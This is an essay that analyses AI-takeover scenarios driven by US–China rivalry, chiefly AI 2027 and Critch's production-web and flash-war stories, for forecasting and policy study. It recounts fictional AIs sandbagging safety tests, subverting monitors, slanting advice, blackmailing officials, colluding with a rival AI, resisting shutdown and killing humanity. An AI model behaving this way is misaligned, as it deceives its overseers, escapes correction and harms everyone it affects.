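# Scenarios in which a US–China crisis leads to a rapid handover of power to AI

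## What counts as handing over to AI, and how such scenarios are written

In a handover of power to AI, AI systems make the important decisions, and people keep at most the formal right to make them. Several published scenarios describe how the United States and China could bring this about without either government setting out to give up power. In these scenarios, each government fears the other and finds that AI works faster than its own officials, so leaders give AI systems authority that proves hard to take back.

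The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with each other and eventually need no people. In other stories, automated systems start or escalate a "flash war" faster than people can intervene. Later scenarios add an open crisis between the US and China. In some stories the crisis causes the handover, in some the AIs stir up the crisis, and in some there is no war at all.

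### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make. It comes in degrees, which air defence illustrates well because armed forces have been delegating decisions there for decades. An example would be a command post that guards a coastal city against missiles.

At the lowest degree of handover, leaders rely on AI *advice*. The system sorts the radar tracks, labels one a hostile missile and recommends an interceptor, and the commander gives the order to fire. The commander's control over that decision depends on what else they know. If only the system can make sense of four hundred tracks at once, a commander who accepts every recommendation has little control beyond the formal power to give the order.

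Under a human *veto*, the system acts unless somebody stops it. Raytheon has described its Patriot missile battery as having "automated operations" with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. How much protection a veto gives depends on the person holding it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The defence think tank CNAS (2017) attributed this to a complex mix of human and machine failures. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, was quoted in Breaking Defense (2017) as saying that with a badly trained crew, an automated system is "a de facto fully automated system".

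With *standing authority*, the commander sets the conditions in advance and the machine then fires without further approval. The US Navy's Phalanx gun already works this way against fast objects closing on a ship (Defense One, 2025). Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system can do the same under defined conditions, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before the machine takes it, although many people believe it does.

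At the last degree the authority has become *irrevocable*. The city may have come to depend on the system because the missiles now arrive too fast for manual defence, the crews who knew how to do it by hand have retired, and switching the system off would expose the city to an enemy who is watching. Or the system may resist, for instance by feeding its operators false reports. In both cases the console may still have an off switch. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the darker of its two endings in these terms. In that ending, people may still formally have to approve things by 2030, but they have little power, because the AIs are so capable and a country that held back would lose to one that did not.

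The same system can operate at several of these degrees within a single week. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the American missile-defence programme Golden Dome, said that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) explains that more automation is needed because interceptors must be matched to missiles within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to decide on each shot. The degree of automation also depends on an organisation's habits. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. The label "autonomous weapon" does not capture these differences, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's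 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what it means.

A handover of power requires delegation so broad that people no longer decide the important matters in practice. A Phalanx gun with standing authority to fire does not qualify, because it controls only the air close around one ship. A cabinet that followed AI advice on everything would have handed over power at the lowest degree, and could in principle stop tomorrow. Loss of control is the worse state, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that matter.

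Researchers have not settled on a definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) surveyed the existing definitions and found disagreement even about whether people might regain control after losing it. They classify events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Their three categories are "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and has human extinction as its model case.

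*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, it always matters who has control and at what level. The radar crew may have lost control of single shots while the commander still controls whether the battery fires at all, and the government still controls whether there is a war. In the scenarios, people delegate decisions to AI at progressively higher levels.

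### Rivalry, crisis and war

Rivalry is lasting competition. Each side automates its command posts because the other is doing so, but this happens through budgets and procurement over years, with some time for testing. A crisis is a sharp dispute with a real risk of fighting. If missiles might arrive that night, a commander has a reason to go from keeping a veto over an AI system to giving it standing authority before dawn, relying on whatever testing it has already had. War is the fighting itself. The link to headquarters may be down, and a crew that insists on approving each shot may be too slow to defend a city.

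Each of the three can lead to another, and a crisis can start a race as well as grow out of one. The European think tank CFG, in the method notes for its AI scenarios, treats US–China rivalry and a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry as separate factors. It defines rivalry as both governments having launched big projects to outpace each other in AI, for example with investments above $10 billion. A Chinese invasion, blockade or quarantine of Taiwan, in its account, would make such an arms race more likely.

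### Misaligned AI and the speed of takeoff

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. These aims can arise without anyone programming them, because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, which may not be the behaviour they want. Suppose the air-defence system was rewarded in training for letting no missile through. It might treat an order to stand down as an obstacle to a perfect record, and its test results would look excellent until somebody gave that order. Kokotajlo and colleagues raise the same worry about their fictional company's model, which may have learned to be honest only about the things that testers can check. A disaster is also possible without misalignment. Stix and colleagues count malfunction as a separate way to lose control, one that would remain even if somebody solved the alignment problem.

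Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months, while a slow one lasts years or decades. In *AI 2027*, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Lifland counts an AI as superintelligent if its lead over the best human, across cognitive tasks, is twice the best human's lead over the median human. Lifland told AXRP that the actual step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take a median of two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of ten years or longer. The team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then lowered the odds of a very fast takeoff, because its model now allows for the training that developers need before they can apply each software improvement.

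If AI takeoff is fast, officials have little time to notice that their systems have changed in kind, but a US–China crisis would have to happen within a short period to coincide with it. A slow takeoff leaves time for several crises and for people to learn from the first one. It is also more likely to produce a multipolar world, in which several states, companies or AI systems are powerful but none is dominant.

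### How the authors of AI 2027 worked

A scenario is a concrete story of how the future could go, written to test whether the steps fit together. It need not be the future its author thinks most likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They began in the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. After finishing a bleak ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

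The authors also ran tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies or AI systems and talk through a crisis turn by turn. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players that opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The authors start there because it is the last moment in the story that feels to them anywhere near a robust prediction. More than a dozen such exercises fed into the scenario.

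In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo explained how games shaped the writing. When the team reached the wilder parts of 2027, they would pause drafting, play several games and return with new ideas. In one game, the players had their AIs design lie detectors that worked on humans, which no one on the team had been thinking about before. The detectors let two presidents check a treaty by questioning each other's cabinets every day. The American president then used the device to test loyalty at home, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

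The numerical forecasts that accompany AI 2027 only partly shaped its story. Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, went in early. The forecasts of dates and takeoff speed came later, when moving events by a year would have required extensive rewriting, so they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median year had slipped to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his single most likely year and changing it would be annoying.

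CFG built its scenarios differently, starting with 25 factors, cutting them to nine and treating each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten futures. For example, it discarded an AI arms race without AI that speeds up AI research, because governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without such AI. The resulting scenarios cover a wider range of possibilities than *AI 2027* but give less detail about how one event leads to the next.

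### What the method can and cannot show

Writing a plan out step by step exposes gaps that an abstract argument can hide. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the drafting of the group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), which the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause in the scenario, but realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist yet. It then added a crash programme to develop that technology.

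The same essay also proposes checking whether every actor in the story has acted in line with its interests. Tabletop exercises help with this because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role. One commenter objected that governments often act on ego or whim. That objection is strongest in a crisis, when a single leader's temper may strongly affect what a government does.

Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write an ending in which governments slow down long enough to solve alignment with a comfortable margin, but could not make the geopolitics believable. This is some evidence that such an ending would be hard to reach, though it also reflects what the team finds believable.

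A coherent scenario can still be very improbable, and Kokotajlo calls the probability of literally this one "extremely small". AI Futures Project compares a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should insist on seeing but which is not enough to win the firm the contract. The group also warns of the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate easily imagined events as more likely. People who have spent a year imagining the events in detail are especially prone to it. A scenario also doesn't show which of its steps are well supported. For example, the goals that the AIs end up with in *AI 2027* were a guess that Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

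Always picking the likeliest next event also biases a scenario in the other direction, because it leaves out upheavals that are unlikely in any given month but likely over several years. An upheaval with a 3 percent chance each month, for example, has about a two in three chance of happening at least once in three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such events. A military crisis over Taiwan could easily be one of them.

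Dated predictions can at least be checked afterwards. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts real progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. However, it found no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario's mid-2026 chapter. So far the technical predictions have held up better than the geopolitical ones, and a crisis scenario depends heavily on geopolitics.

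### The six links

The general route from a US–China crisis to a handover has six steps. The command post can illustrate each one.

1. A US–China confrontation arises while AI is capable enough to matter. The city's defenders already have a system that outperforms them.
2. Fear of the rival leads leaders to delegate. The commander gives the system standing authority.
3. Leaders overrule warnings about the systems. An engineer reports that the system hid a failed test, and the minister keeps it running.
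4. Misaligned AIs exploit the confrontation, and the rival AIs do not cancel each other out. The system exaggerates the threat so that nobody dares to switch it off, and the enemy's system does nothing to expose it.
5. Delegation spreads to industry and government. The factories that build the interceptors go over to AI management, and then so does the ministry that pays for them.
6. People cannot reverse it. By the time the minister wants the authority back, no one is left who could run the defence, the factories or the budget without the machines.

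The order of events varies between scenarios. In some, the AIs scheme first and provoke the US–China crisis themselves. In *AI 2027*, rivalry between the two countries is enough on its own to drive the plot to its end.

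## AI 2027: a US–China race without a war

The United States and China do not go to war in either ending of *AI 2027*. They spy on each other, launch cyberattacks on each other's data centres and move forces around Taiwan. In the "race" ending, which the authors found more plausible, this rivalry is enough to cause a complete handover of power to AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues tell the story through two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain's models run from Agent-0 in late 2025 to Agent-5 two years later, and each does more of the work of building the next.

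### The theft of Agent-2

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Some Communist Party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to end the West's advantage in chips, but the leadership chooses espionage instead. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. In February it shows the model to American officials, who are most interested in its hacking ability because thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once. The President considers nationalising the company but, after advisers from the tech industry object, settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract.

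The new terms come too late to stop Chinese agents from stealing Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Using an insider's credentials, the agents copy the weights in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little immediate damage because DeepCent has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries then reposition forces around Taiwan.

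These moves are the closest the two governments come to a military crisis on their own initiative, and "AI 2027" mentions them in a single clause. No leader hands any power to an AI because of them. The theft matters because China, which had been well behind, is only two or three months behind from then on. American leaders cite that figure when they decide whether to slow down.

Meanwhile OpenBrain has started handing over its own work to AI to move faster. In March 2027 it puts 200,000 copies of Agent-3 to work on coding. By June most of its staff can no longer contribute usefully, and managers have begun to ask Agent-3 how to allocate resources and handle the government. They are wary at first but relax as its short-term advice turns out well. The government responds to Chinese spying by demanding security clearances for everyone who works on the models. In the process, employees who sympathise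 with AI safety lose their access or their jobs, because the company and the government fear that they might talk to the press.

### The President's question

By August 2027, AIs do most of the AI research, and the mood among the few officials who know this is as grim as in the worst years of the Cold War. They wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave the other side blind and defenceless, or undermine nuclear deterrence.

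The President asks whether it is safe to connect these systems to military command networks. So far the armed forces have only tried out older models, for data analysis and surveillance. OpenBrain, which built the systems, assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient.

The White House believes it must keep going or lose catastrophically to China. If China threatens the American lead, the government could invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry, and give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for DeepCent. The Pentagon also draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres as a last resort. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and gets agreement on an emergency shutdown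 system.

Chinese leaders have more reason to want a treaty because they are losing the race, but their approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement. Chinese hawks again urge action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips.

### The memo and the vote

Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed. OpenBrain also puts Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, because the model is a superhuman hacker and the danger of Chinese infiltration is extreme. This gives Agent-4 control of the network that is supposed to contain it, and is the first transfer of authority for which China is a stated reason.

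Testers then find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, almost as if the model had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover while working on unrelated things. Researchers circulate a memo about these warning signs, asking the company to shelve Agent-4, return to Agent-3 and use it to build a successor that people can understand. OpenBrain's leaders take an interest, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

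In October somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. European governments demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives, which hears both sides. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 extra safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because of the two-month gap, in effect giving a suspect AI the job of designing its successor.

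Those who want to continue tell the committee that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or gets a last-minute treaty. This argument is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the August plan to pool American computing power, which is how the United States recovers its lead in the other ending. In its summary of the scenario, AI Futures Project adds that the executives and senior defence officials who make the decision stand to lose a lot of power if research slows, so they may want to continue anyway and can cite rivalry with China as a respectable reason.

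### The last month of control

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. Lifland explained in AXRP episode *50* (Filan, 2026) that an escaped copy might get caught and would have far less compute than the AIs still inside the companies, so it would probably lose to them. An AI that stays gets to advise the company and later the government, and it gains power because people keep finding it useful.

Agent-4 therefore builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes have removed the warning signs, and in November it starts using Agent-5 internally. With access to the company's messages, Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. It can predict what evidence would make the committee stop, and ensures that none appears. It offers profitable products, more efficient power plants, weapons research and untraceable cyberattacks on China. The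 committee sees a chance to win the race outright and gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas, while keeping a monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed.

In the same month, China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own arguments about misalignment. Most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he rejects the offer.

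In October, the United States keeps going because China is only two months behind. By November, China is three months behind and asking for terms, but the United States will not stop because it is ahead. It seems that no position in the race would have persuaded these leaders to pause.

By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost all do so for hours a day. They keep all their formal powers but defer to Agent-5's judgement, because it explains things better than their staff do and because officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who use it. Agent-5 slants its advice, trades favours between politicians and may blackmail an occasional stubborn official when it is sure it can get away with it.

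Kokotajlo and colleagues argue in an appendix that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible for the committee, which wanted to hear that all was well, but less obvious for a whole government, where lobbyists usually face opposition from other lobbyists. However, in the story Agent-5 advises most of the important people at once, which no lobbyist does.

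AI 2027 says December 2027 was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Lifland also told Filan that the point of no return comes around the end of that year. Agent-5 has no robot army at that time, and AI 2027 says people could probably still shut it down if they tried. Humans lose control because the people who could switch Agent-5 off depend on it, like it and see no reason to. In practice, Agent-5 already holds power through its advice before it has the physical means to resist a shutdown.

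The claim that December is too late is one of the harder ones in the story to test, because it depends on how people would behave over the following months. A serious accident or a second leak could still change minds, though the plot has few such events.

### A war scare that the AIs stir up

By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it, and Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring system. Only DeepCent-2, the new Chinese model, understands what is going on, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two have different aims, but they agree to support each other against the humans. A later section examines whether this bargain is plausible.

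Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can supply weapons that withstand all of this. Senior officers put aside their discomfort at taking people out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment throughout the armed forces and the arms industry. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument.

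The President worried about this step in August 2027, but it comes several months after people last had a real chance of control. A strict rule that a person must approve every use of a weapon would not have saved anyone in this scenario, because by 2028 that person would be relying on Agent-5's advice. To make a difference, a safeguard would have to apply in the autumn of 2027 to the decisions about which model builds its successor and which model advises the cabinet.

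The handover also helps to cause the war scare. Agent-5 can frighten the generals because they already trust it, and it has reached an understanding with China's AI beforehand. It exploits real distrust between the two countries, which follows a theft, a round of cyberattacks and a rejected offer of a pause. AI 2027 describes the race with China as the AI's "excuse" for ever broader deployment, and adds that people needed little persuading because they wanted to deploy it anyway. The scenario leaves open whether the Chinese weapons existed when Agent-5 described them. By 2029, partly because of Agent-5's warning, both countries have such weapons, including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them.

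To speed up rearmament, both governments create special economic zones where they waive the usual regulations and let AI act as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come for the very high pay. Agent-5 directs these workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, giving them detailed instructions for building factories. The stated purpose is defence, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and Agent-5 is becoming able to operate without human labour, which it could not do in December 2027.

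### The deal and the takeover

In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms build-up. At the AIs' suggestion, they also agree to replace both national systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. International monitors watch each side swap its old chips for ones that run the new model. The leaders give up their own AIs to get peace and a treaty they can verify.

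The real bargain is between the two misaligned AIs, which would rather not fight each other. Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both. The General Secretary had asked for a deal in November 2027, when an agreement to pause could still have helped. The deal he gets two years later leaves no rival system that might have a reason to oppose Consensus-1.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and kills almost everyone.

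Lifland told Filan that the AI waits this long because it loses little by waiting and wants to be very sure that it can survive without people, though the team did not think much about the exact timing. The authors are less sure about the killing than the story might suggest. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50 percent, and he recalled that many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. Control would have passed to Consensus-1 even if it had let everyone live, because people would still have had no say in what it did with the planet.

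### The same vote the other way

In the slowdown ending, the committee again splits 6–4, but the majority votes to slow down because of public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can coordinate only by sending each other messages in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They isolate older copies of Agent-4 and question each one about the same piece of research. The copies can't agree on a story and tell contradictory lies, which gives OpenBrain the evidence it needs to shut Agent-4 down.

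Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. This makes it much less capable than Agent-4, speeding up research about 20 times rather than 70. DeepCent starts to close the gap. In November 2027, to protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, as the White House had planned in August, to give OpenBrain most of the compute of its five leading American rivals. By December the American and Chinese models are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent, and by February 2028 it is ahead again.

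The rivalry continues in this ending, and in some ways war is closer than in the other one. The danger here comes from people. In December 2027 China wants both sides to slow down, is considering war if they don't, and is already preparing to invade Taiwan. Diplomats discuss pauses, joint projects and international inspectors, but nothing comes of the talks. In February 2028 the President asks an improved model, Safer-3, for advice and gets three strategies: hold back and let China overtake, race for a decisive advantage, or make a deal. He chooses to race, gambling that China won't fight or that the two sides can come to terms before a war turns nuclear.

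American leaders then delegate much the same things to AI as in the race ending. The President asks the AI about geopolitics, the AI plans factories in special economic zones, and the Pentagon gets priority access to the new robots. At a summit in June 2028, some American delegates wear earpieces to hear the AI's advice. In July the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government in return for a share of the resources in space. The American AI, Safer-4, reports the whole conversation to the White House. The two AIs also design a Consensus-1, and in 2030 they help bring down the Communist Party in a bloodless coup.

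So the vote does little to limit how much authority people give to AI. It gives researchers a few months to make the AI trustworthy before it receives that authority. If their work had failed without anyone noticing, the rest of the story could have gone much like the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this branch makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and they say they don't recommend it as a plan. Lifland told Filan that even here the intelligence explosion is uncomfortably fast and that the people in charge could not have been very confident of success. The result is also far from democratic, at least at first. Ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President, control the world's most powerful AI, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think this group could keep that control permanently.

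### What the authors have since changed

In his comments on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Kokotajlo admits that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks it would probably find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping from its data centre. Steven Veld wrote the 2026 scenario partly to explore this possibility in a world with several closely matched American companies. In his version, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it.

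This correction makes the better ending harder to reach. When the committee votes, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and the company depends on it for research. If a majority voted to slow down, a struggle with the AI would follow, and the rivalry with China would give the AI a possible ally. In August 2027, American intelligence agencies in the story already worry that a rogue AI might ally itself with a foreign power.

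Some of the forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved later and others earlier. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top human experts at practically every cognitive task had gone from 2028, when the scenario came out, to 2030. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published that August, projected that the milestone would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 percent. The group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude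 any slowdown that a government might impose.

Veld argues that events would unfold similarly if they began in 2030 or 2035, because the plot depends more on a fast takeoff than on the year. That seems right for events inside the company but less clear for the contest between the two countries, since the leaders in office and China's access to chips could be quite different by then. For now the contest is about as close as the scenario predicted, even though China has not merged its AI projects. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts Chinese models about four months behind American ones on one combined index of benchmarks, but suggests that the true gap is wider.

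## The production web and flash war stories

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several futures in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is to blame. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, one AI system deceives the company that built it, and its successors gain control of the world. Most of Critch's stories concern the production web, in which the harm comes from commercial competition without a war. Two very short stories about a flash war do involve enemy states, but they end in destruction rather than AI rule.

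### Companies that stop needing people

The first version, 1a, starts with management. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and rival tech companies turn it into a "management assistant". It reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon discover it can also manage staff directly and settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers and sometimes chief executives, because companies that don't use it fall behind.

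The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without outside input. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

Few people have reason to complain at this stage, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy. Lawyers can't build an antitrust case, because that requires showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human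 survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Version 1b ends the same way, but the software writes code, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and one of the automated companies later builds the management software.

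Governments play a larger role in version 1c. Some banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how their aims will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their output and exports boom. Stricter countries do the same or become less important. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so the companies keep operating.

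In the production web story, states compete for investment, much as tax havens do. They don't fear an attack or hand their weapons over to AI. A US–China version would have to add the rivalry, which isn't difficult, because a government that sees economic growth as a matter of national survival has a stronger reason to loosen its rules than one that only wants the tax revenue.

### What stays the same when the actors change

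Critch calls what these versions have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a process among many agents that tends to play out regardless of which agent carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times without changing the destination.

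The production web passes the same test. Whether managers lose their jobs before or after engineers, and whether companies abandon the banks or the banks automate, machines end up running the firms and moving the money. The outcome depends only on human institutions eventually falling behind.

The fixed element is competitive pressure to produce. Critch calls it a control loop, a feedback process that keeps a system on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Faster ways of producing win customers and investment, and slower ones, including those that rely on people, disappear. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether a market has monopolies, unions and independent regulators than who runs its largest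 company.

Fixing or closing one company therefore achieves little, since a competitor can take over its role. Critch wants both AI systems with strong preferences against pushing people aside and institutions that reduce competitive pressure. He uses the analogy of a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one walker.

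One admiring reader of the post objected that the stories assume a very efficient economy, in which much of business always makes the most profitable change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to dealing with machines. This weakens the claim that the process is robust, because the process depends on competitive pressure. A later section considers how fast automation could spread in practice.

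### The fast version

Version 1d compresses the story into little more than a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, invents a currency called GasCoin. To get people to use it, CoinMart releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make deals and hold money without human managers. These programs look for profitable business relationships on the web, arrange them by email and take a cut.

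Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict how companies and stock markets behave, and some have started their own AI research. A few set up anonymous news sites and leak true information about companies to make those companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company.

The public benefits enormously. One organisation hires 100,000 carpenters and, with the help of robots, gives away 10,000 houses a day, rising to 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Homeowners who might resent the fall in house prices get free cars and yachts. Some officials are worried, but resistance is hard to organise because the handouts look generous.

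At the start of the second year, one of the organisations brokers a deal in which every nuclear power gives up its nuclear weapons. Some of the leaders agree under pressure from armed drones, and the public celebrates. Three organisations then cover the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day until its resources run out. The organisations avoid a conflict by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors.

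In the production web stories, states surrender military power only in the disarmament deal, which they accept in a time of peace and prosperity, in response to bribes and threats. An AI that can already send armed drones to heads of state doesn't need an international crisis to make them comply.

### Flash war

The flash war stories are only a few sentences long. Countries A and B each develop AI to monitor foreign powers' weapons, hoping to deter the other. In version 1a, both countries set their systems to respond to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

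Version 1b puts humans in the loop by having a team watch each system's output, under public instructions to retaliate with everything if it shows an attack. A's system malfunctions and shows one of the teams false information, the team follows its instructions, and again everyone dies. The humans make no difference because they know only what the system shows them and have orders to act on it. An air-defence commander who has only the system's advice to go on is in the same position.

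Both versions involve the same process, deterrence, in which each side answers a major threat with a major threat. Critch accepts that these wars could be called accidents and that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But a faulty detector is only this dangerous when two countries distrust each other and have no way to calm things down. He adds that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, though it could also end in extinction if both sides kept building autonomous weapons.

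| Version | Who does what | What drives it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production web 1a | Software replaces managers first; companies abandon the banks | Pressure to produce | Machines use up what people need to live |
| Production web 1b | Software replaces engineers first | Pressure to produce | The same |
| Production web 1c | Banks automate; some states loosen their rules | Pressure to produce | The same |
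| Production web 1d | Automated organisations make the deals from the start | Pressure to produce and trade | The same |
| Flash war 1a | Machines retaliate by themselves | Deterrence | A false alarm kills everyone |
| Flash war 1b | People retaliate on a machine's warning | Deterrence | The same |

Each set of stories covers only part of the route from a crisis to a handover. The production web stories cover the later steps, in which delegation spreads through industry until people can't reverse it. The flash war stories cover the first two steps, a confrontation and delegation out of fear, but end there because nobody is left to govern.

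In the comments under the post, one reader tried to build a fuller version. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems because the systems have done well in other fields. The systems are loyal but bad at bargaining, and they sincerely advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats. Once those threats start a war, either events move too fast for leaders to intervene, or leaders could take back control but choose not to because they still see the AI as their best hope of winning.

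Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted the premise. He argued that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should also be able to forecast that its threats might end in mutual destruction, and that a loyal one would warn its government. The reader answered that leaders might misjudge which tasks their systems were good at, especially if a competitor was pressing them to deploy early. Shulman's argument seems right about an AI with broadly superhuman judgement. It is weaker for systems that armed forces might buy sooner, which could be excellent at tracking missiles but poor at predicting what a frightened government will do.

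### Where do the owners lose out?

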